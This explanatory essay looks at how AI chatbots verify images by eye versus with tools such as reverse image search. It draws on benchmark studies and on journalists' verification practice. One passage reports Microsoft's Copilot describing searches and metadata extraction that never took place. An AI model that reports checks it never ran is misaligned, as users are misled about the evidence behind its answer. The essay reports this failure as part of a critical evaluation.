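# When AI models should use forensic tools to verify images instead of judging by eye

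## What does it mean to check an image instead of judging it?

Verifying an image means finding out where it came from, what it shows and whether the words attached to it are true. Journalists and open-source investigators, who establish facts from public material such as posts, maps and satellite images, have done this by hand for years. Now that chatbots accept images, many people put the same questions to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A model can judge the image unaided, relying only on how it looks and on its training, or it can use outside software to run a check, such as a search for earlier copies of the image, and base its answer on the result.

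In a hypothetical case, a user uploads a photo of a street under a metre of brown water, with cars piled against a wall. The caption reads "Porto, yesterday", and the user asks, "is this real?" The photo is authentic, but a press photographer took it three years ago in a town in northern Italy, and a stranger has since reposted it with the new caption.

Requests like this are now routine. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of how social media users ask for verification, cites 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, though these cover claims in posts generally, not only images. Google receives more than one million requests a day to check for SynthID, the invisible watermark its AI tools add to their output, according to Constantin's *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (2026). Weekly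 use of AI chatbots for news has risen from 7% to 10% worldwide, according to the University of Oxford's summary of the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey. The Decoder lists checking the reliability of news sources among the common uses, at 33%.

### Five questions in one

"Is this real?" is really several questions, and the flood photo gets a different verdict depending on which of them the model answers.

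| Question | Answer for the flood photo |
|---|---|
| Did an AI system generate the file, or did someone alter it? | No |
| Did anyone publish it before? | Yes, news sites did three years ago |
| When and where did the photographer take it? | Three years ago, in northern Italy |
| Who took it? | A press photographer, not the account that posted it |
| Does the caption fit? | No |

The photo passes the check in the top row but fails all the others. A model that stops after the first check will correctly call the photo real but leave the user believing that Porto flooded yesterday.

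Researchers call an authentic picture with a false caption an out-of-context image, and they treat it as a separate problem. *COVE* (2025) is about predicting an image's true context and then whether its caption is true. It used an existing collection of fact-checked images, after removing every manipulated or fake one. Software that scores pixels for signs of generation would have nothing to detect in the remaining images.

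The split above is close to one that journalists already use. *Image, Tell me your story!* (2024) builds on the "5 pillars" that Urbani set out in 2020: provenance, source, date, location and motivation. Motivation means the photographer's reason for taking the picture, not a reposter's reason for sharing it. Provenance in that framework covers only the question "Was the image used before?", but in most writing on the subject, and in the sections that follow, it covers the whole origin of a file: who made it, when, with what device or software, and where it first appeared.

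The questions also depend on one another. If an AI system generated the whole scene, there is no photographer to name and no date on which the flood happened. Checking the caption requires comparing it with the date, the place and the source. Sometimes one finding is enough to show that the caption is wrong. If a news site published the flood photo last year, the flood didn't happen "yesterday", even if nobody knows which town the photo shows. But failing to find an older copy doesn't prove that the photo is new, because the search engine may not have indexed it.

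### What the model has to go on

Software cuts a picture into small square patches before a vision-language model processes it. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to image input for its Claude models, gives the patch size as 28 by 28 pixels; OpenAI uses 32 by 32 for many of its models. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, processes these together with the words of the question, and produces its answer one fragment of text at a time. It does not receive the picture as a file that it can open and inspect. In the flood photo, the patches may hold part of a number plate, a shop sign or a style of roof tile. The model relates them to patterns from its training and gives an answer that those patterns make likely.

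Some relevant information never reaches the model. Claude receives no metadata, the information stored alongside the pixels such as the camera model and the time of exposure, and OpenAI's models don't process metadata or original file names either. So a model judging by eye cannot use the recorded date of the flood photo, even when the user's file contains it. Fine detail may also be lost. For Claude models from version 4.7 on, software first shrinks a picture of 3840 by 2160 pixels to 2576 by 1449, which leaves about 45% of the pixels. Older Claude models get about 14%. A model whose training ended months ago also has no record of yesterday's weather in Porto, and more detail in the picture would not supply it.

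Anthropic tells developers not to rely on Claude to detect fake or synthetic images. How often AI models in general detect them correctly by eye has to be measured, and the answer has been changing.

### How a tool call works

A tool call is a structured request by which a model has outside software run and receives the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets the process out in five steps, with a weather lookup as the example. With the flood photo and a reverse image search, which takes a picture as its query and returns matching or similar pictures on the web, they would go like this:

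1. The application sends the model the user's question, the photo and a list of the tools it may call. Each entry has a name, a description and a specification of the input the tool expects.
2. Instead of an answer, the model writes a request: the name of the search tool, plus a reference to the uploaded file.
3. The application reads the request and runs the search.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the result added. Here that might be three news pages carrying the same photo, the oldest from three years ago.
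5. The model writes its answer, or writes another request, in which case the loop goes round again.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the developer's description of the tool and the result, but never the tool's code. It therefore has little evidence of whether a search engine is good beyond what the developer has told it and the results themselves. The result is added to the model's context (the text and images it uses to produce an answer) alongside the question and the picture, so nothing in the mechanism forces the answer to follow the result. For example, a model can request the search, receive the three news pages and still write that the photo shows Porto.

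The kind of search the software runs matters. In a test reported in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), the search chatbot Perplexity received an Associated Press photo of the October 2024 floods in Valencia. Its output listed the format of a number plate with a blue European Union band, stucco walls with stone trim, and muddy brown water. Perplexity searched the web for these details, refined its search terms, and found the right place, date and photographer, though this success was not typical of the test. A reverse image search on the same photo instead computes a fingerprint from its colours, shapes and textures, looks for that fingerprint in a database, and returns articles that ran the exact picture, many with the photographer's credit. Both are tool calls, but only the reverse image search looks for this photo rather than any photo that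 fits the same description.

### Who decides what the model can check

A model can only call the tools that the company building the chat product provides. Anthropic runs four tools on its own servers: web search, web page retrieval, code execution and a search over other tools. Reverse image search isn't among them, so a developer who wants it has to connect it.

Google's Gemini app offers different checks. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a signed-in user can have roughly ten images in any 24 hours checked for a SynthID watermark and for Content Credentials, which are cryptographically signed metadata on a file's origin and edits. These checks are relevant to the top row of the table, and Content Credentials may help with a few of the other rows if the flood photo carries them. The watermark test can also vary between products. According to Google's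 help page for Gemini, the app recognises only content from Google's own tools. The public SynthID website recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. However, Rijo reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026) that the site's terms ban bulk checking by software, so it is unlikely to be connected to a busy chatbot.

The product also determines which file a tool receives. A metadata reader needs the original file, and Google warns users on its help page that a screenshot won't work. If the user took a screenshot of the flood post, or if the application re-saved the upload in a smaller format, the tool may return nothing because of that handling, regardless of the image's history. Resizing varies even between one company's products. OpenAI's API passes images to GPT-6 Astra at their original dimensions by default, up to a very large limit,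 while OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* says the consumer app resizes images before analysis.

It makes little sense to blame a model for skipping a reverse image search when it has no tool for one, but we can ask it to tell the user that it has no way to check the image.

### Terms and numbers

That last response counts as deferral. A model defers when it runs a suitable tool and bases its answer on the result, or when it tells the user that no available check settles the question. Running a tool and ignoring the result doesn't count. Suppose 100 users upload the flood photo. If the model follows a search result for 70 of them, tells 10 that it can't settle the question, and answers the other 20 by eye, it has deferred 80 times out of 100.

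Routing means choosing which tool, if any, to use for a question. Of the five questions in the table, three (earlier publication, time and place, photographer) might go to a reverse image search and one to a watermark test. The fifth needs no tool of its own once the others are answered. Whether a given tool call is worth making is a separate calculation.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that reports 80% confidence on 100 pictures is right on about 80 of them. The same idea applies to tool calls. If a model can name 95 of 100 famous landmarks unaided but only 40 of 100 ordinary streets, it should call a map tool much more readily for the streets.

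A detector is a classifier trained to score how likely an image is to be generated or manipulated. Its recall is the share of fakes it flags, so a detector that flags 90 out of 100 fakes has a recall of 90%. Its specificity is the share of authentic images it clears, so one that clears 855 out of 900 has a specificity of 95%. The base rate is the share of fakes among all submitted images, so 100 fakes in 1,000 submissions is a base rate of 10%.

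People tend to read a detector's recall as the chance that a flagged image is fake, and it isn't. With recall r, specificity s and base rate b, the share of flagged images that really are fake is

*rb* / (*rb* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)).

In the example, the detector flags 90 fakes and 45 authentic photos, so two flags in three are right. If the base rate of fakes falls to 1%, the same detector flags 9 of the 10 fakes in 1,000 submissions and about 50 of the 990 authentic photos, so only about 15% of its flags are right. Its flags can therefore be useful on a platform full of generated pictures but badly misleading in a newsroom that receives mostly authentic ones.

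### Three ways to get it wrong

A model may tell the user that the flood photo does show Porto yesterday without having run any check. It may have accepted the caption because the scene looked like a flood in southern Europe and Porto is in southern Europe. Some answers also describe checks that never took place. When CJR gave Microsoft's Copilot a screenshot of an earthquake photo from Myanmar, Copilot reported searches on three engines and metadata extracted from the file, though the file had no metadata.

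A model can also run the wrong check. A watermark test on the flood photo correctly comes back negative, but that doesn't show when or where the street flooded. CJR describes a less obvious case, in which an OpenAI model identified a photo of a house damaged in Morocco's 2023 earthquake as a picture of shelling in Ukraine. The model had searched the web with words instead of the image itself, and many photographs show a partially collapsed kitchen ceiling.

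The third possibility is that a model runs a suitable check but misreads the result. Rijo quotes two possible outcomes from the SynthID site, "watermark detected" and "watermark not detected". The second may mean that no AI was involved, that the picture came from a generator without SynthID, or that heavy editing removed the signal. A model that concludes "the photo is authentic" has claimed more than the test can show. Google's help page for Gemini contains a similar overstatement. It says a missing watermark means Google's AI did not make or edit the image, but further down it says a watermark may go undetected after many alterations. A positive result can also be misread because, as Constantin points out, it does not distinguish a picture that AI made from one that AI only edited. CJR recorded another kind of misreading, in which GPT-5 called a Reuters photo from Gaza AI-generated because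 a search had not found it in reputable outlets.

A score for correct answers doesn't distinguish between these failures, and it can miss them entirely, because a model that never checks will sometimes guess right. The trace, a log of the model's tool calls and their results, helps to separate them. If the model checked nothing, the trace is empty, even if the final answer describes a check. If it ran the wrong check, the trace contains a call to a tool that could not have answered the question. Finding a misread result requires comparing the tool's output with the model's final sentence.

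## How good is an AI model's own judgment of an image?

How well a model judges an image depends on the task. Models have become much better at telling generated pictures from photographs, at least in tests with clean images. They did far worse at working out where a news photo came from, although the main test of that is more than a year old.

### Ten press photos, seven chatbots

In August 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested seven chatbots: two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. It showed them ten photos of news events by professional photojournalists and asked whether each photo was real, who took it, where and when. An answer passed if it got the place, date and photographer right. Columbia Journalism Review reports that 14 of 280 queries (5%) passed. GPT-5 did best, passing just over a quarter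 of the time. A fact-checker could have found the same details fairly quickly by following the links from a reverse image search.

The chatbots could search the web as well as look at the image. But most of them first described the picture in words and then searched for those words, so an early misreading affected everything that followed. This happened to Grok with the photo of the Valencia floods that Perplexity traced correctly. Grok picked up many of the same clues, including the number plate and the architecture, but it gave too much weight to a T-shirt with the words "Venice Beach". It narrowed its search to Venice Beach in California and Venice in Italy, and reported floods in the Italian city because the other clues suggested Europe. It then had little chance of finding the right date or photographer, because it was looking for pictures of the wrong flood.

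The chatbots made the same kind of error with other photos. Most recognised the Vatican in a May 2025 picture of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for one of his predecessors, usually Francis, and so got the date and photographer wrong too. The testers suspect that the training data held far more pictures of the earlier popes. Overall, the chatbots were best at identifying places, followed by dates and then photographers.

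Every chatbot also called at least one of the ten authentic photos AI-generated, and o4-mini-high mislabelled six. Sometimes a chatbot labelled a downloaded copy AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photo real, or vice versa.

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test with newer models, so the 5% describes only the chatbots of August 2025. Ten photos is also a small sample. GPT-5's lead came partly from the reverse image searches it occasionally seemed to run, so it is weak evidence that the model had become better at judging pictures.

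### Portraits: models against people

The best evidence that models have improved comes from a narrower task, telling real portraits from AI-generated ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models the same portraits that 1,667 adults had judged in an earlier experiment. The real portraits were photographs from a public collection. For each one, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 wrote a description and then generated a new portrait from it. Excluding practice images, there were 66 photographs and 132 fakes. People and models first saw four labelled examples, then judged one portrait at a time as real or AI. Each person judged 20 portraits, and each model judged all 198.

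The researchers scored both groups by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real photos labeled real and the share of fakes labeled fake. Someone who always answers "real" scores 50%.

The adults averaged 85.2%, with people in their twenties scoring 88.5% and people in their sixties 65.9%. In June 2026, the best of 14 models scored 87.1%, about the same as young adults. Among five new releases tested four weeks later, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 caught all 132 fakes but mislabeled 22.7% of the real photos as AI-generated, so its overall score was 88.6%.

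A newer or more expensive model was not always a better one. Anthropic's claude-opus-4.8 scored 64.0%, nearly 23 points below the company's cheaper claude-sonnet-4.6.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A single accuracy figure combines how well an observer can tell fakes from photos with how readily the observer says "AI". Suppose an observer scores every picture for how artificial it looks. Fakes get higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (*d′*) is how far apart the groups are, and the criterion (*c*) is where the observer draws the line between "real" and "AI".

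Let *H* be the share of fakes called AI (the recall) and *F* the share of real photos called AI (one minus the specificity). Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. An observer who calls 84% of fakes and 16% of photos AI has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. One who calls 98% of fakes and 50% of photos AI has almost the same *d′*, but a *c* of about −1. The two are equally good at telling the groups apart, but the suspicious one has a balanced accuracy of only 74%, against 84% for the neutral one.

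| Observer | Real photos cleared | Fakes caught | Balanced accuracy | Criterion *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults of all ages | 85.7% | 84.7% | 85.2% | about 0 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 98.5% | 87.1% | 92.8% | +0.44 |
| claude-fable-5 | 77.3% | 100% | 88.6% | −0.97 |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 31.8% | 96.2% | 64.0% | −1.10 |
| llama-4-maverick | 98.5% | 18.2% | 58.3% | +1.45 |

People of every age showed little bias toward calling images AI or real, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell the two apart, fell from 2.33 among those in their twenties to 0.87 among those in their sixties. The models' biases varied widely, with claude-opus-4.8 calling almost everything AI and Meta's llama-4-maverick calling almost everything real.

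In the study, claude-fable-5 had the highest sensitivity, with a *d′* of 3.41 against 3.13 for gpt-5.6-sol. It scored lower because its decision criterion was too far from neutral. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, its balanced accuracy would be about 96% under the bell-curve model behind these formulas.

The criterion matters even more when fakes are rare. Take 1,000 portraits, of which 100 are fake. At the rates in the table, claude-fable-5 would flag all 100 fakes and about 204 real photos, so only a third of its flags would be right. gpt-5.6-sol would flag 87 fakes and about 14 real photos, and roughly six flags in seven would be right. (That last figure is shaky, since it rests on a single mistake in 66 real photos.)

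### Verdicts that flip, and reasons that follow them

Kim and colleagues then repeated the test five times for each model, changing only which labelled examples came first. Across the six rounds, the models changed their answer at least once on 25.7% of the images. Some of this is random variation, because a model can give different answers to an identical request. To measure this, they sent four of the June models the same request twice. claude-sonnet-4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers when the request was identical and 6.8% when the examples changed, so the examples clearly affected its answers. For gpt-5.5 the figures were 9.1% and 11.4%, so most of its instability was random.

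The models that led in July mostly did well again in the five extra rounds. gpt-5.6-sol averaged 92.1%, though it fell to 84.5% in one round. claude-fable-5 averaged 91.9% and changed its answer on 11.4% of the images, the lowest share of any model. Someone who uploads a picture to a chatbot normally supplies no labelled examples, and we can't tell from the study how the models would do without them.

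Each model also had to give a one-sentence reason for each verdict. Nearly half of the 3,738 reasons mentioned skin or surfaces that looked too smooth. Models that gave this reason were right 24.4 percentage points more often than average on fakes, but 77.6 points less often on real photos. This pattern makes sense if models say "too smooth" whenever they answer "AI", whether or not the answer is correct. The words "natural" and "realistic" showed the same pattern with the answer "real". The reasons did carry some information, since among portraits that the models called AI, the verdict was right 12.2 points more often when the reason mentioned smoothness. Still, a user learns little more from a fluent account of waxy skin and odd lighting than from the verdict alone.

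Stated confidence was more useful, at least in the newest models. Many of the June models were overconfident, one by 29 points. But gpt-5.6-sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and it was 8.5 points more confident when right than when wrong. A model like that could, in principle, answer the easy cases by eye and use a tool for the doubtful ones.

These findings apply to clean, square portraits from two generators as they were in July 2025. The test images had also been on the web since August 2025, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would raise the models' scores.

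### Dented cars and spoiled food

Results differ for other subjects and newer generators. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 authentic photos of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photo, and six image generators each made a picture from each description, giving 1,200 fakes. In the study, 136 adults without forensic training judged 20 images each. Four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) judged all 1,400 images without labelled examples.

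People were right 64.8% of the time and made both kinds of mistake about equally often. The models never called a real photo fake, in 800 judgments. But they caught only 32% to 58% of the fakes, and their success depended heavily on the generator:

| Generator | Fakes caught by people | Fakes caught by the four models (average) | Fakes caught by the best dedicated detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
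| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |

All four models that Tan and colleagues tested beat the human average on balanced accuracy, scoring from 66% to 79%. The paper also reports overall accuracy, by which GPT-5.1 gets 41.9% and looks much worse than a person. That comparison is unfair to the models because six in seven of the images they judged were fake, while people saw equal numbers of real and fake images.

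Still, a "real" verdict from these models is very weak evidence that an image is authentic. If one in ten photos submitted to an insurer is fake, a given photo has a 90% chance of being authentic before any check. At the models' average recall of 44%, a "real" verdict raises that chance to about 94%, or to less than 91% if the fakes come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A "synthetic" verdict is much stronger evidence, since the models never called a real image synthetic in this test.

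The three dedicated detectors did even worse, catching 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes. This is weak evidence about detectors in general, because two of them were published in 2020 and 2023, well before these generators existed.

Qwen3-VL-235B, which was tested in both studies, had a balanced accuracy of 87.1% on the portraits and 66.2% on the dispute photos. A high score on portraits therefore doesn't guarantee a similar score on dispute photos, such as one of a cracked phone. The tests differed in several ways, including the subjects, the generators and the labelled examples, so it is hard to say which difference caused the drop.

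The models could also answer "unsure", but did so in only 9 of 5,600 answers, all from GPT-5.1. People did so in 5.4% of theirs. The models' confidence was misleading in this test. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time when it rated it 7, and it was often most certain when it wrongly accepted a fake. Still, the models' answers contained some of the necessary information. When Tan and colleagues combined verdict and confidence into one score for how synthetic an image looked, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a fake above a real photo 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. So, as with claude-fable-5, part of the problem was the model's threshold for calling an image fake, although here the models were too trusting instead of too suspicious.

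Asking several models didn't help much, because they tended to fail on the same images. All four were wrong together on 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the roughly 10% expected if their mistakes were independent. People tended to fail on different images from the models. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes, and a participant rejected it because nobody would serve the two together. All four models called it real, with a confidence of 6 or 7. On 18.8% of all the images most people were right and most models wrong, and on 10.4% it was the other way round. Combining people and models could therefore help, if there were a good way to decide which to believe when they disagree. Both groups were wrong on another 15.2% of the images, where no rule for choosing between them would help.

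### Newer generators are harder

*Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six models on detecting generated faces without reference images. On average, they caught 80.6% of the images from the generator Flux.2 Pro but only 50.4% of those from Gemini 3. The paper describes the lower figure as close to chance, but that is true only if the models also flagged about half of the real photos. A model that caught half the fakes and flagged no real photos would do much better than chance.

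People also find newer AI-generated images harder to identify. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a data analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identified about 71% of images from early versions of the generator Midjourney, but only 54% of those from models released since 2025. The 88.5% that young adults scored on portraits therefore overstates human ability, and a model that beats that score may still miss many of the fakes people see online.

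Chatbots are also no better at recognising AI images when their own company's software made them. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots, and reports that ChatGPT failed to recognise a fake it had generated moments earlier. AFP (2025) found that Gemini had accepted a protest image as genuine although Google's own AI had made it. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), who tested chatbots for the news-rating company NewsGuard, found that ChatGPT failed to identify 92.5% of videos from OpenAI's generator Sora once the visible watermark was gone.

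The New York Times found that the tools generally did better on real images than on fakes, but most missed AI edits to authentic photos. Kim and colleagues, Tan and colleagues and *Beyond Generation* all used wholly generated pictures, so we can learn little from their scores about real photos in which someone has changed one face or added smoke.

### Questions people actually ask

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested AI models on claims that were already circulating, whereas laboratory tests use pictures that researchers have chosen. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors.

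Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, calling real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. Grok mistook a fire near Glasgow Central Station for an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. In about ten of the 39 errors, a model linked apparently authentic footage to the wrong place, date or event, which even a perfect detector of AI-generated images would not have prevented.

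Some errors disappeared after Full Fact published its article. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture now rejected it. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to change their answers about a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II moon mission, but two other Gemini models still called it real. The pictures were the same but a search could now find new evidence, which is a good reason not to count the later answers as better judgment by eye. The models were therefore weakest in the first hours of a story, before anyone had published a correction.

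OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact's trial used the developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. The second point is a serious objection to using the trial to measure how well models judge images, because a model given only a link may never process the image. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its own retest on the Gemini website consistently debunked the claims. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, by which time the fact checks were available to search. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

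### What better eyesight can't supply

There is a reasonable case for trusting a strong model's judgment by eye. On portraits, gpt-5.6-sol did better than the average for any age group of people, and its confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Judging by eye also works on a screenshot that has lost its metadata, and it needs no outside service. When a user only needs to know whether a generator made a portrait, and there is no watermark or signed record to check, such a model's opinion may well be the best quick evidence available. Models have also improved quickly, and the ones that beat young adults came four weeks after the ones that matched them.

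Looking things up doesn't always improve a model's judgment much, either. In *EviScene*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed models 1,527 images without captions and asked whether the situation in each was factual. The answer didn't depend on how the image was made, so a generated picture of a documented event could count as factual. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 75.9% by eye and 78.1% with web search, image search and tools for reading sources. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained about six points with these tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained nothing.

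The tools made a larger difference to whether the model could back up its answer. Wang and colleagues counted how often a model gave the right answer with sufficient grounds for the fact that decided the case. For GPT-5.5, this rose from 3.7% by eye to 50.5% with the tools. These figures come from an AI grader, and some of the gap is unavoidable because a model that has looked nothing up has little evidence to cite. But the evidence matters to anyone who has to act on the answer. A newsroom can check a link to the original photo, but it can't tell from the answer alone whether a guess based on appearance is correct.

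Judging images more accurately by eye would not be enough to establish a photo's provenance. Even with perfect sensitivity and a neutral criterion, a model could only confirm that the flood photo captioned "Porto, yesterday" is a real photograph. The picture may contain clues to the place, but it doesn't normally contain the photographer's name or the date a news site first published it, and the same flooded street could look much the same in either year. The model has to look beyond the pixels for these facts about the photo's history.

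## How do investigators verify an image, and what does reverse image search add?

Journalists and human rights investigators worked out how to trace pictures long before chatbots accepted images, and their guides describe mostly the same steps. The most formal is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) published for investigators whose findings may be used in court. *Verifying Online Information* (Urbani, 2019) is written for newsrooms and organised around five pillars, from provenance to motivation. Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts, crimes and disinformation using public material, covers almost the same five questions for ordinary users in *A Beginner's Guide to Social Media Verification* (2021).

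### The order of work

With the flood photo captioned "Porto, yesterday", an investigator who followed these guides would go roughly like this:

1. Save the post early, because the account may delete it. OHCHR's minimum for use in court is the web address, the page's source code and a capture of the full page. The investigator also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and then works only on a copy.
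2. Look for earlier copies of the photo. Urbani calls this the most important check, because the account, date and place attached to a repost may all be wrong for the picture.
3. Identify the person who took the photo, who may not be the person who posted it. In Urbani's example, an eyewitness in Cairo films an event and sends the video to a friend in Paris, who puts it online.
4. Establish the date and place. The timestamp on a post gives the time of upload, not the time of the photo. Most social platforms strip out the camera's own record, so the investigator often has to use maps, shadows and weather reports.
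5. Seek corroboration from outside the picture, such as another person's photo of the same street. OHCHR warns about circular reporting, in which several pages seem to confirm each other but all copied the same post.
6. Write down the question, the assumptions, the search terms and the engines that led to anything useful, so that someone else can repeat the work. OHCHR doesn't ask investigators to record every search result, which would take too long.

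OHCHR describes its version as a cycle because a later finding can send the investigator back to an earlier step. For instance, a shop sign found in step 4 gives the investigator new words to search for in step 2.

Investigators examine the pixels forensically late in the process, if at all. *Citizen Media Research and Verification*, a framework for human rights workers, puts the review of metadata, provenance and content before expert consultation, which includes detecting counterfeits and is optional. A chatbot that starts by judging whether a picture looks AI-generated nearly reverses this order.

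Chatbots also can't telephone people, which is one of the best ways investigators verify an image. On Urbani's scale for rating how well a newsroom has verified a photo, the top rating on four of the five pillars requires contact with the source or photographer. For the fifth, the date, the best evidence is the camera's metadata combined with other checks. A model that has only searched the web should therefore present its answer as a finding from public pages, even when the search went well.

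### Why cheap checks come first

Urbani recommends first checking whether the event happened at all, and only then working on the image. If a video is said to show long queues at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the investigator would start by finding out whether anyone has reported problems there. Yesterday's weather in Porto takes a minute to look up. If the city was dry, the caption is false, and a user who only wants to know whether to believe the post can stop there.

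The order of the other checks depends on their cost and on how often they settle the question. Suppose check A takes *a* minutes and settles the question with probability *p*, while check B takes *b* minutes and settles it with probability *q*, whatever A's result. Starting with A takes *a* + (1 − *p*)*b* minutes on average, and starting with B takes *b* + (1 − *q*)*a*. So A should go first when

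*p*/*a* > *q*/*b*,

which means that it settles more cases per minute. Say a reverse image search takes one minute and settles 40% of cases, while matching the street to a map takes 30 minutes and settles 60%. Searching first then takes 19 minutes on average, and mapping first takes just over 30. These figures are made up, but the search would still deserve to go first if it settled only one case in twenty.

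How often a reverse image search settles the question depends on which kinds of false images are circulating. Bellingcat wrote in 2021 that manipulated images were far rarer than old images with misleading captions, which is a strong reason to search for old copies before checking for signs of editing. Image generators have since weakened that argument. In Full Fact's 2026 list of chatbot errors, fake or altered pictures are about as common as recycled footage, although the list covers only what the chatbots got wrong, not everything in circulation.

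A search can still help with a generated picture, because it may lead to a fact check or to the account that first posted it. After a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, in November 2025, a picture of an injured man in a carriage spread widely. An account that had posted it appeared to confirm that it was AI-made. Full Fact's report on the images noted this, along with visual clues such as garbled text on the police uniforms.

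### How the search works

A reverse image search has four stages, and software carries out only the first three.

1. The search engine turns the picture into a compact code. One simple kind of code, a fingerprint, comes from shrinking the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and writing 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one. The result is 64 digits that barely change when someone resizes the picture or saves it at lower quality. Another kind, an embedding, is a long list of numbers from a neural network trained to give similar pictures similar lists.
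2. The engine compares this code with the codes in its index, which it has already computed for pictures on the web pages it has visited. With fingerprints, it can count the digits that differ. With embeddings *u* and *v*, a common measure is the cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
3. The engine returns a ranked list of matching and similar pictures, with links to the pages they came from. The top result is usually not the oldest.
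4. A person opens the pages, checks that the picture really is the same one, and reads the dates and captions.

The 64-digit code illustrates the principle, though commercial engines use more elaborate ones. A search fingerprint has to tolerate changes such as resizing, unlike the hash that investigators compute when they save a file. Changing a single pixel should produce a completely different hash, so investigators can use a hash to prove that nobody has altered the file, but not to find a resized copy.

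At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, a TikTok video supposedly showed a huge queue of panic buyers at an Aldi in Haarlem, in the Netherlands. Bellingcat's researchers uploaded a still from it to Bing. The results included a similar picture from a 2011 YouTube video titled "ALDI Sonderverkauf in Kiel" ("Aldi special sale in Kiel"). The software found the match, but a person had to notice that the date ruled out the pandemic story. A sign in the picture for a German hairdressing chain then helped confirm that the video was filmed in Germany.

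### What a match proves

A picture on a dated page existed by that date, which is enough to rule out "yesterday" for the flood photo. The page doesn't show exactly when the photo was taken, and the older caption may also be wrong. OHCHR advises investigators to write "first copy found online" instead of "first copy online", because an earlier copy may have disappeared or been shared by email or in a private group.

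The date on the page also needs checking, since the picture may not belong to the article. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) describes a search for the origin of a video of a military convoy in Lithuania. None of the results was the original. Several were pages for other YouTube videos, which matched only because the convoy video was among their suggested videos when Google saved the page. These saved pages were useful because they gave the original's title. But a page from 2015 can match a picture from 2017 in the same way, and a model that used only the page's date would date the picture two years too early.

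### What no match proves

A search with no match usually proves much less, because the picture may be new, come from a private group, or be on a site that the engine doesn't cover. Jhaveri (2026) points out in *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine* that the public engines search only openly indexable websites. An investigator who has collected pictures from elsewhere can build a private index and search that. Jhaveri, a BBC reporter, did this with pictures from Russian social media to identify soldiers fighting in Ukraine.

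How much a failed search should count depends on how well the index covers that kind of picture. Let *q* be the chance, before searching, that the photo is an old one, and let *h* be the share of such old photos for which the engine finds an earlier copy. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the photo is old becomes

*q*(1 − *h*) / (*q*(1 − *h*) + 1 − *q*).

Suppose *q* is 50%. If the engine finds 80% of old press photos, an empty result lowers the chance that the picture is old to about 17%. If it finds only 20% of old phone pictures from private chats, the chance is still 44%. An empty result is therefore useful evidence about a picture that newspapers would have run, but nearly useless for one that was never widely published. It doesn't suggest in either case that the picture is AI-generated, although GPT-5 concluded that about the Reuters photo from Gaza.

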